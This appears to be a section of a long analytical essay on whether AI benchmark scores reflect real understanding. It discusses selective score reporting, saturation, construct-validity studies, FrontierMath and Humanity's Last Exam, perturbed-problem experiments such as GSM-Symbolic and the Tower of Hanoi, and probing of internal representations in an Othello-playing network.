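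Exams written for people have a further problem as tests of models, because they depend on facts about people. In *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, Riemer and Peter (2026) give the example of the bar exam, which helps predict who will be a competent lawyer because, in people, the understanding needed to pass carries over to the job. A model might pass without being able to advise a nervous client. Bean and colleagues give a less obvious example, the American mathematics exam AIME. Candidates can't use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score is therefore a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

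### Selective reporting and saturation

Companies can choose which tests, settings and attempts to publish. OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each came with two scores on the mathematics test FrontierMath, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, got 11% for o3-mini in its own evaluation. In a comment on the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an Epoch AI staff member guessed that the higher scores came from some mix of extra computing power, tools and voting among many attempts, and doubted that the public could get that performance from the model. Both scores may be accurate, but only the lower one describes what a customer could expect.

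Benchmarks can also become saturated, which happens when the best models score so high that the scores no longer distinguish between them. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in benchmark design. A thousand questions of equal difficulty detect small differences in ability, but only near that difficulty. Spreading the same number of questions across difficulties covers a wider range, but leaves fewer questions at each level and so makes the measurement noisier.

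This limited range can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose the score follows the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^−x), where x is ability relative to the test's difficulty, and ability rises by three units a year. Scores in successive years could then be 5%, 50%, 95% and 99.8%. The first two gains in score look dramatic and the last looks like stagnation, even though ability rose by the same amount each year.

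### How well researchers check their own tests

Bean and colleagues examined how often the makers of benchmarks deal with such problems. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed test for language models. Twenty-nine experts then answered the same list of questions about each paper. The main findings were:

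- 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- About 39% relied at least partly on whatever data were easiest to obtain.
- 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.
- 53% offered any evidence that the test was valid.

The low use of statistics matters because many tests are small. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about six points, which is larger than the gap between many competing models.

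A test can be sound even if its creators never defended its validity, so the review doesn't show that most benchmarks are invalid. It also excludes tests that companies released without peer review. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, although leaked questions have probably raised its scores. They object mainly when people treat it as a measure of logical reasoning. A sceptic can use the review to question the names developers give to abilities, but needs other evidence to show that models lack those abilities.

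### Separating ability from size

One of the reviewers, Ryan Othniel Kearns, also tried to measure construct validity statistically. In Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, he begins with the method psychologists use to find abilities behind test scores:

x = Lf + e

x is a list of one model's scores on many tests, and f is a shorter list of its hidden abilities. L records how much each test depends on each ability, and e covers whatever affects only one test, such as confusing instructions. The method looks for the abilities that best explain which scores rise and fall together. If scores on several mathematics tests rise and fall together but not with scores on history tests, that is evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

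Language models complicate this because bigger ones tend to do better at nearly everything. The method may then report a "general ability" that is mostly a measure of size. Kearns therefore made two changes. He let each ability depend on the logarithm of the model's number of parameters, and he replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−α(θ − β))

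where θ is ability, β is the test's difficulty and α is how sharply the score responds to ability. The constant c is the score from guessing, for example 50% when there are two options.

Kearns's data came from 4,395 openly available models and 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, including spotting sarcasm, counting objects and keeping track of items that people swap. In the ordinary version of the method, a single ability accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared, and it correlated moderately with model size. In his version, three abilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first mattered most for counting and simple parsing, the second for sarcasm and common sense, and the third for puzzles with many steps, which mainly the largest models could solve.

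Kearns concludes that the single general ability was an illusion created by model size. His results support this less well than he suggests. When he used the S-shaped curve but left size out, he got nearly the same three abilities, accounting for 41%, 37% and 14%. The split into three therefore seems to come from the curve. Adjusting the scores for size lowered the average correlation between the puzzle sets only from 0.64 to 0.48, so something besides size makes a model good at many of them. And if making models larger makes them more able, an ability that tracks size may still be real.

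He also tested whether the abilities he proposed could predict the best models' scores on a puzzle set he had left out. These predictions were better than a rival method's on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Both methods had a much lower average error than predictions from model size alone. The thesis therefore shows that scores contain information about a model beyond its size, but it doesn't establish which abilities produce them. The models were all open models from a leaderboard that closed in March 2025, so the results may not carry over to today's best systems.

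### Humanity's Last Exam

Nearly 1,000 experts wrote the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which appeared in early 2025. One asks for a translation of Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone, and another asks how many paired tendons a particular bone supports in a hummingbird. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam.

According to Riemer and Peter, GPT-4o initially scored 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%. By January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 38.3%. The full exam is no longer a frontier test. In *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had classed it as a "legacy" evaluation by October 2026 and was using a version called HLE-Diamond in its main index instead.

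The low starting scores partly reflect how the experts chose the questions. They tried each one on leading models and rejected it if a model answered correctly. Two equally good models might each answer a random half of a large pool of questions correctly. If an exam kept only the questions the first model got wrong, the first would score zero and the second about 50%. Some of the early rise in scores on the real exam could likewise have come from newer models getting different questions wrong than the models used to filter it.

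Riemer and Peter conclude that the rise in scores means only that models have got better at the kinds of questions the exam contains. That is a fair reading of this one exam, whose creators agree that a high score "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". But Riemer and Peter are wrong to say that a test score measures nothing in an AI except performance on that test, because a score on one test helps predict scores on others.

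### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath consists of original problems that mathematicians wrote and checked, and Epoch AI keeps them unpublished. Tier 4 is the research-level section, and specialists may need days for the hardest problems. A model can write and run short programs before it submits a final answer.

The best score at FrontierMath Tier 4's launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that the model also solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the score as 98%.

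The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes the corrected version, which addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. The errors cannot explain most of the rise. A score of 5% on the original 50 problems is two or three correct answers. Even if the best model of July 2025 had answered all 12 of the later-corrected problems correctly, it would have solved about 15 of the 43, or 35%.

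Leaked problems are also an unlikely explanation. If GPT-6 Astra could solve only 5% of unseen problems but perfectly recalled any it had seen, about 97% of the problems would have had to leak to explain its score. A model that had memorised the original answers would also have failed wherever the corrections changed them. However, OpenAI supports FrontierMath, which is one reason to want other tests.

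The rise in Tier 4 scores shows a large gain in solving very hard problems with definite answers. It doesn't show that the model could prove its answers, because Tier 4 problems require only a final result. Mathematicians sometimes guess an answer correctly from a pattern long before anyone can prove it, and a model that runs programs can do the same.

First Proof (2026) tested AI systems on their proofs, not just their final answers. In October, it gave them ten research problems, each with a known solution of at most 12 pages. The systems had 24 hours and no human help, and thirty experts graded the anonymised results. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, and ProofCouncil, a system built around Astra, solved nine. The reviewers found the exposition weak and judged that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. Still, Astra's results show that it can do more than guess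 final answers.

A score near 100% doesn't mean that a model can do nearly all of mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026) introduced a test of 68 problems that nobody had solved. GPT-6 Astra, with a budget of $300 per problem, solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. In the same month, the same model could score 98% or 3%, depending on which problems the test included.

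### Do many tests together do better?

Defenders of benchmarks can accept these criticisms and reply that each applies to particular tests. First Proof avoids leaks by using a new batch of problems each time, and a shortcut that works on one test is unlikely to work on forty.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known attempt to combine tests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a single scale built from nearly 40 benchmarks. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

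expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−a(C − D))

where C is the model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. Because models overlap across tests, the index can compare two that never took the same one. If models A and B both took an old test, and B and C both took a newer one, B links A to C. The index can therefore follow progress after individual tests saturate.

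Epoch AI set the scale of its index by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5, on a medium setting, a score of 150. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166, which Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, therefore doesn't make it 11% more capable than GPT-5. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes the more serious objection that benchmark data may be enough to rank two models but not to measure the gap between them. If so, the slope of the index's trend, which forecasters need, means little.

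The index works because scores on different tests correlate strongly. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) discusses two possible explanations. Models may have an underlying general capability, somewhat like IQ in people. Or companies may work on each subject separately, for example by buying training data for it, and release a model once all the scores have gone up. The second explanation is more compatible with the sceptics' view, because it predicts weakness in subjects companies have not yet worked on.

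Desai and colleagues found that tests of "reasoning" correlated with tests of "knowledge" about as well as with other reasoning tests. In a comparison covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, the scoring format predicted better than the tested ability which tests would resemble each other. Tests that used an AI judge to mark free-form answers were especially alike. A high score on a reasoning test is therefore weak evidence of reasoning in particular. It may still be good evidence of some broader ability, since Desai and colleagues didn't remove the effect of general capability before comparing the tests.

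Tasks that no company is likely to have trained for can help decide between the two explanations. Epoch AI has a set of puzzles from a game that it keeps secret, and models have improved at them anyway. On MirrorCode, a test of rebuilding large programs from scratch, models do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results suggest that models have learned something general, at least within reasoning and programming. But when Epoch AI had models play a long strategy board game repeatedly, they improved little, if at all.

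### Slips and missing concepts

Average scores also don't show how reliably a model uses an ability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single attempt. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and closely related questions, their average fell to 85.8%.

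The size of the fall suggests that most of these failures are slips, rather than evidence that the models don't really understand the easy questions. If consistency means four right answers in a row, a model that slips at random 3% of the time would manage it 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the time. A model that understood 97% of the questions perfectly and the rest not at all would stay near 97%. The results are closer to the first pattern, and the top five models solved every group of related questions at least once. The failures are also concentrated in visual perception, which was involved in 73% of wrong answers across all the models tested.

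### Do scores predict usefulness?

The evidence is weakest on whether higher benchmark scores mean more useful systems. Scores on one benchmark predict scores on others well, and they predicted METR's time horizons before that measure saturated, but time horizons are also based on tests. Epoch AI treats the link between its index and real-world impact as an open question. Its polling shows that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task.

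Some newer tests are closer to whole jobs. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on demanding work in fields such as chip design, law and finance, and the best model scored 12%. That score is a reason not to read too much into Tier 4. But like the first scores on Humanity's Last Exam, it is a poor measure of what models lack, because the test is meant to be hard for the best current models and the history of such tests gives little reason to expect a low score to last.

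### How much of premise 2 is left

Premise 2 of the sceptical argument holds that measured performance overstates what current systems understand. If understanding means being able to apply what one has learned to unfamiliar cases, benchmark results now counter much of that premise for mathematics and programming. Using new, private problems rules out most leaks, and systems now succeed on such problems even when they involve proofs or unfamiliar programming languages. The premise remains plausible for work that nobody can mark quickly, because there are few good tests of such work. If understanding means having an accurate internal model, a score can't establish whether a system has one, as the taxi-route system showed.

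Even where scores overstate ability, the effect on a forecast may be modest. The index rose 16 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 15 points a year. If scores have always overstated general ability by 8 points, and index points are a meaningful unit, a forecaster who extends the trend to some required level of ability would be wrong by about six and a half months.

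The error is larger if the overstatement is growing. If half of those 16 points came from companies training for what is on the tests, real ability would be rising half as fast, and every remaining interval in the forecast would double. The most direct way to check is to compare scores on old tests with scores on newly written ones, because a growing overstatement should widen the gap between them. First Proof plans its next batch of problems for January 2027.

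## Experiments that alter problems or introduce new concepts

A program that looks up falling distances in a table and one that computes them from Newton's laws can get similar scores, but asking about a time missing from the table distinguishes them. Researchers test language models in the same way. They change the names, numbers or length of a problem that a model can solve, or they invent a concept that isn't in the training data and explain it to the model. A model that has grasped the structure of the problem should handle these changes better than one that matches the problem to old examples.

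The results can be hard to interpret because changing a problem may make it harder as well as less familiar, and a model can fail for reasons unrelated to understanding, such as a limit on how much it can write.

### School arithmetic with altered details

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, based mostly at Apple, turned 100 word problems from the arithmetic test GSM8K into templates for their 2024 paper *GSM-Symbolic*. Each template has blanks for names and numbers, with conditions that keep the answer sensible. The team filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test, then gave them to 25 models.

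They also made the problems harder by adding conditions. For example, they added a second price cut and a discount on large bills to a question about the cost of a phone call. In another variant, they added a detail that sounds relevant but isn't. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

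These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the models:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-27B (Google) | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning. Changing the names and numbers provides only weak evidence for this, since GPT-4o's score hardly changed. The team also emphasise how much scores varied among the 50 versions. Gemma2-9B averaged 79%, but its best and worst results were more than 12 points apart. Chance alone could produce a gap that large. If a model had a 79% chance of getting each question right, its score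 on 100 questions would have a standard deviation of √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100), or about 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically differ by about 18 points. In an appendix, the team accept that the drop in scores from the original questions is not statistically significant under a test that some critics prefer.

The extra conditions hurt the small models badly but didn't hurt o1-preview, an early model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. So even in 2024, not every LLM had this weakness.

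The irrelevant details are much better evidence, because they lowered every model's score by far more than chance could explain. One problem gives the current prices of school supplies that Liam is buying and adds that prices were 10% lower last year. When asked what he should pay now, o1-preview took 10% off everything. Exam questions rarely contain useless information, so the model may have reasonably assumed that the detail mattered. To check this, the team first showed some models eight solved versions of the same question without the extra detail. This helped some weaker models considerably, but not the models that had been good at the original questions.

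People make similar mistakes. Around 1980, French researchers told 97 primary school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six combined the numbers to give an age. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that changing a name wouldn't affect a pupil who really understood the mathematics, but they didn't give their questions to any pupils.

In The Yale Review, Mitchell uses the kiwi problem to illustrate the jaggedness of AI in 2026, but the models that failed it date from 2024. Scores on the questions with irrelevant details were already rising then, from 54% for GPT-4o-mini to 77% for o1-preview. On Humanity's First Exam, the best models of 2026 rarely missed an easy question but were less reliable when the question was repeated or varied. Small changes therefore still cause mistakes, though less often than the kiwi problem suggests.

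### Longer versions of the same puzzle

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare. A larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. The rule for choosing each move stays the same as disks are added, but the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), also from Apple, used this puzzle and three others to test "reasoning models", which write out their working before they answer. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with more disks their accuracy eventually dropped to almost zero. Near that point they also started to write less working, although they were well below their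 output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no real difference.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. In one puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people had to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who could be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, yet Apple had counted every such attempt as a failure. Lawsen also cited a model that had stopped listing Hanoi moves "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a program that would print the moves, they nearly always solved the 15-disk puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves, but he ran only a few trials.

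Shojaee and colleagues responded by removing the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They defended the remaining results, and they were right about output limits. Lawsen's own estimate is about 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) per move, so a solution for eight disks needs about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. The models also made illegal moves long before they reached that limit.

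Larger puzzles must have made the individual moves less reliable. A small, constant error rate can also cause a sudden collapse, since a model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would solve the 5-disk puzzle 97% of the time, the 8-disk puzzle 77% and the 12-disk puzzle only 2%. But that model would get through 40 moves without a mistake 96% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, yet with eight disks it typically made its first mistake around move 40.

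Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated both disputed tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still struggled with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

The same team tested River Crossing using only solvable puzzles and got a very different result from Apple's. Gemini could take 100 pairs across in a four-person boat. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. Shojaee and colleagues had suggested that models did badly at River Crossing because large examples are rare on the web, but if that were the reason, 100 pairs should have been harder than five.

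Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got round the accumulation of errors. In their system, each call to a model sees only what it needs for one move. The system asks repeatedly until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. If each answer is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right move with probability

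1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 99% and k = 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 96 million moves. A 20-disk puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, so the system would have about a 99% chance of finishing without an error. Meyerson and colleagues completed a puzzle of this length with fairly small models, but they had divided the work into steps themselves. Their method suits jobs that someone already knows how to split into small pieces whose answers can be compared, and finding that split is often the difficult part of a new project.

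Newer models still have this problem. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine types of puzzle and reports a "sharp collapse" on long Hanoi problems.

How much this matters for forecasts depends on whether a program counts as a solution. Shojaee and colleagues say it shouldn't. They compare writing one to using software in an integration exam, and add that models have probably seen the Hanoi program in training. This is a good reason to exclude tools from a test of unaided reasoning. But superintelligence forecasts concern what AI systems will be able to do, and those systems will have computers. If a model can write a correct program to list 1,023 moves, its inability to list them unaided would rarely matter at work.

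### Defining a concept and then misusing it

Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues examined an assumption behind ordinary exams in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). A teacher can judge from a few questions whether a pupil understands a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. If models can misunderstand them in ways no person would, correct answers to the same questions are much weaker evidence of understanding.

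"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. But when they had to write or edit examples of a concept they had just defined, they failed in about 40% of cases. GPT-4o, for instance, explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

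A person who gave all three responses would seem very strange, but the last response suggests that GPT-4o had some understanding of rhyming. It had knowledge that would have exposed the mistake but didn't use it while writing. Models trained to check their work are more likely to catch such errors, although one of the seven, DeepSeek-R1, already had such training.

A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), by Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, tests for this with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles built around simple ideas such as "inside" and "above". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked models to state the rule in words as well as produce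 the finished grid.

When the grids were written as text, some models were as accurate as people, but their stated rules more often relied on superficial features than on the intended idea. When the grids were shown as pictures, accuracy fell sharply, yet many of the stated rules were right and the models failed to apply them. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' ability with text and understated it with pictures. However, the rule a model states may not be the one it used.

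### Invented languages

Invented languages can test Bender and Koller's assumption that a system without meaning can only memorise. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tested the related claim that LLMs only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. They described invented languages to models in English, without examples of the desired output. They chose rules that required text very unlike ordinary writing, so familiar patterns would usually lead a model to the wrong answer.

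The models were GPT-4o, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Qwen3 (with and without written-out reasoning). Each produced 50 responses to each task. The team also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their tasks and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

One task used a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. The first prompt included the list but asked for a normal English story. The second described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. A model that merely echoed its prompt would use the rare pairs about equally often in both stories. For GPT-4o, they made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in the typical English story and 57% in the typical story in the new language.

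In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant verb after each verb and mark it with the ending *-qw*. When the instructions also said that the added verb should have an unrelated meaning, every model chose less closely related verbs.

The hardest tasks were translations between two invented systems. In one task, *-qw* marked the past tense in the first system and the future in the second, and a correct translation had to follow about 15 such rules at once. A harder version replaced words with digits and punctuation. On a scale where 1 means a close match to the correct answer, Qwen3 with reasoning typically scored 0.65 on this version, and it sometimes produced exactly the right answer. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo-2 and Llama-3 scored zero.

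These results refute the claim that LLMs can only reuse superficial patterns. A few clear successes are enough to refute a claim about what models can never do, provided that memorisation and luck can't explain them. The results don't refute Mitchell's view that LLMs understand unevenly, and Zimmerman and colleagues don't claim to have found humanlike understanding.

The paper is less convincing about benchmarks. Models that struggled with the invented languages had done well on standard tests (OLMo-2, for example, had scored 88% on GSM8K), and the paper takes this as a sign that such tests often don't measure the ability they are meant to measure. But following 15 unfamiliar rules at once is much harder than school arithmetic, and the paper gives no human scores on its tasks for comparison. Most people would probably do badly on the version with digits and punctuation.

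The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so their failures don't show what current systems can't do. The most informative comparison is between Qwen3 with and without written-out reasoning. On the hardest translation, its score was about ten times as high when it wrote out its reasoning. Without that reasoning it did no better than GPT-4o, and anyone who had tested only that setting might have concluded that the model couldn't understand the rules.

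### A test that isn't modelled on people

Hector Zenil of King's College London thinks that most AI tests, including grid puzzles like those in ConceptARC, reward systems for behaving like people. His team's test measures abstraction, which he treats as finding a short description of data, and prediction. He considers both abilities central to science. For example, "keep doubling" describes the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and predicts the next number, while a random sequence has no description much shorter than itself.

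The team gave this test to leading LLMs, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and gradually made the problems more complex. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil says that the models did poorly even when the problems were only slightly harder, and that newer versions did worse than older ones. He concludes that the models patch together things they have seen before, and that developers are tuning them to look intelligent on tests designed around people.

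The decline is a problem for forecasts that extrapolate from rising test scores, because the same method applied to Zenil's test would have predicted falling scores. But newer models have become much better at programming and research mathematics over the same few years. Either those fields don't depend much on the skill that Zenil measures, or models can succeed in them another way. Zenil's definition of superintelligence is also unusual. He requires a system to be flawless at abstraction and at predicting whatever can be predicted, while most forecasters require only that it far outperform people.

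Zenil told Nautilus that the view that pattern matching and more data are enough is "more right than I believed at the beginning". He attributes recent AI proofs partly to symbolic tools, which follow explicit logical rules and are now connected to LLMs. The tools' contribution matters for a theory of LLMs, but a forecast of what AI systems will do can include the tools.

### What a failure can prove

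Linguists distinguish *competence*, what a speaker knows, from *performance*, what the speaker says on a particular occasion. Someone who knows how to multiply will still get most 12-digit multiplications wrong without paper, because memory and attention are limited.

The same distinction applies to models, so researchers have to rule out other explanations before concluding from a failure that a model lacks an ability. They can repeat the question, let the model write out its working, ask for the answer in another form, or supply part of the solution. Qwen3 succeeded at the translation when it wrote out its reasoning, which suggests that it could represent the rules but needed space to apply them. Giving models the method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help, which suggests that their difficulty was in carrying out a long procedure.

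To show that a model lacks a concept, a sceptic therefore needs failures that persist despite repeated attempts, extra working and helpful examples. Ideally, the failures would also follow a recognisable wrong rule. The irrelevant-detail problems came fairly close to meeting this standard for the models of 2024. Two models made the same mistaken subtraction in the kiwi problem, and examples didn't help several others. But these results aren't evidence about future models.

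But the distinction shouldn't be used to excuse every error. If a model has an ability but uses it only half the time, a customer can't rely on it, and an employer may not care which kind of failure it is.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make a broader argument against drawing conclusions from odd mistakes. The two philosophers define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and say that it becomes more general as the range of goals and environments widens. Their reasoning is roughly:

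1. There are countless possible goals and environments, and no uniquely correct way to weight them.
2. Intelligence therefore can't be reduced to a single scale without arbitrary choices.
3. AI systems differ from people in design and history, so they should have different strengths and blind spots.
4. Even a very capable AI should therefore sometimes fail at things people find obvious.

Conclusion: a bizarre failure doesn't, by itself, show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

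They apply the same standard to successes. A high IQ test score may indicate wider abilities in people, but it doesn't establish them in an AI.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give an example from image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a neural network gives it the wrong label. Critics took this as proof that the networks had learned nothing real about the objects, but a 2019 study found that they were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also point to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

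They are right about single mistakes, and their argument is a good answer to anyone who dismisses AI because of one kiwi problem. It is a weaker answer to a broad pattern of failures, because on their own definition, a system that fails across many kinds of goals and environments is less generally intelligent than one that doesn't. The comparison with optical illusions also omits people's ability to correct for them. A person who sees two equal lines as unequal can measure them and trust the ruler. A blind spot matters less in a system that can discover it and compensate, which GPT-4o failed to do with its own rhyme.

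### Jagged ability and the date of superintelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence can grow exponentially only if it can be measured on a single scale. If it can't, forecasts of exponential growth have a problem. They also doubt that AI will outperform people at virtually all intellectual tasks, and consider it much likelier that AI will greatly exceed people at many tasks while remaining worse at some.

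If an AI system's weakest important abilities lag behind its average, superintelligence, by the usual definition, would arrive later than average scores suggest. Suppose all its abilities improve at the same speed, but the weakest important ones are three years behind the average. A forecaster who extends the average will then be about three years early, because superintelligence requires nearly all of the important abilities. The error shrinks if the weak abilities improve faster, but if some don't improve at all, superintelligence never arrives, however high the average gets.

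The experiments with altered problems fit Sutskever's remark that models generalise much worse than people. But they can't measure the size of the gap, because most didn't test people on the same problems. They also don't show that the gap is permanent.

The history of ARC-AGI, the puzzle series that inspired ConceptARC, gives some idea of how long particular weaknesses last. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced it in 2019 to test whether a system can learn a new rule from a few examples. LLMs did badly for five years, until a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024 with a very large computing budget. Leading models first scored in the low single digits on a harder version released in March 2025, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on it by February 2026.

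ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. Leading models scored below 1% at launch. That score is poor evidence of a lasting limit, because models started almost as low on ARC-AGI-2. But it does show that models that had become good at inferring rules from examples couldn't yet discover them by exploring, which many people would consider a closely related skill.

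## Studies of what language models represent internally

A model may lose one of ARC-AGI-3's games because it never worked out the rules, or because it worked them out but failed to use them. Researchers often can't tell which from its moves alone, but they can also examine its activations, the numbers each layer of the network produces as it processes input. On a model-based account of understanding, some of these numbers should mirror the structure of whatever the model is reasoning about. If Sutskever is right that good prediction requires a model of the world, researchers should be able to find one in the activations.

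### Reading a fact and then changing it

Researchers usually start by training a probe, a small separate program that predicts some fact from the model's activations, such as which squares of a game board are occupied. If the probe is accurate on activations it wasn't trained on, those activations contain that fact in some form.

Finding a fact with a probe doesn't show that the model uses the fact. The list of moves in a game is enough to work out the position, and so is almost any scrambled copy of the list. A powerful probe might work out the position itself, and researchers would then wrongly attribute the result to the model. The model might also carry the information without using it.

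The second step is therefore an intervention, in which researchers change the activations until the probe reads a different fact, let the network finish its calculation, and check whether the output changes to match. If they change a white disc to black in the network's representation of the board and the network then predicts moves that suit the altered board, the representation affects its predictions.

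### Othello

Li, Hopkins and colleagues did both with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to their own colour. A legal move must flip at least one disc, so which moves are legal depends on the discs' current colours, which may have changed several times.

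The team trained a small GPT-style network to predict the next move in a game from the earlier ones, without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board. After training on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the team left every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data.

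The simplest kind of probe, which takes weighted sums of the activations, misclassified more than 20% of the squares. A probe with one extra layer misclassified only 1.7% at best. The second probe misclassified about 26% on an untrained network, so its low error rate depended on what the trained network had learned.

To intervene, the team repeatedly adjusted the activations x by

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

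where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board and α sets the size of each adjustment. They changed one square in each of 1,000 ordinary positions, then compared the network's predicted moves with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The network made 0.12 errors per position on average, while its predictions from before the change would have contained 2.68. In another 1,000 positions, which can't occur in a legal game, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The network can't have seen those positions in training, so it must have applied something like the rules to the board it represented.

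The simple probe had failed because it tested whether each disc was black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) studied the same network and found that simple probes could read the board if they instead tested whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that all of them learned the board's layout, with similar internal features, so the result wasn't limited to one network.

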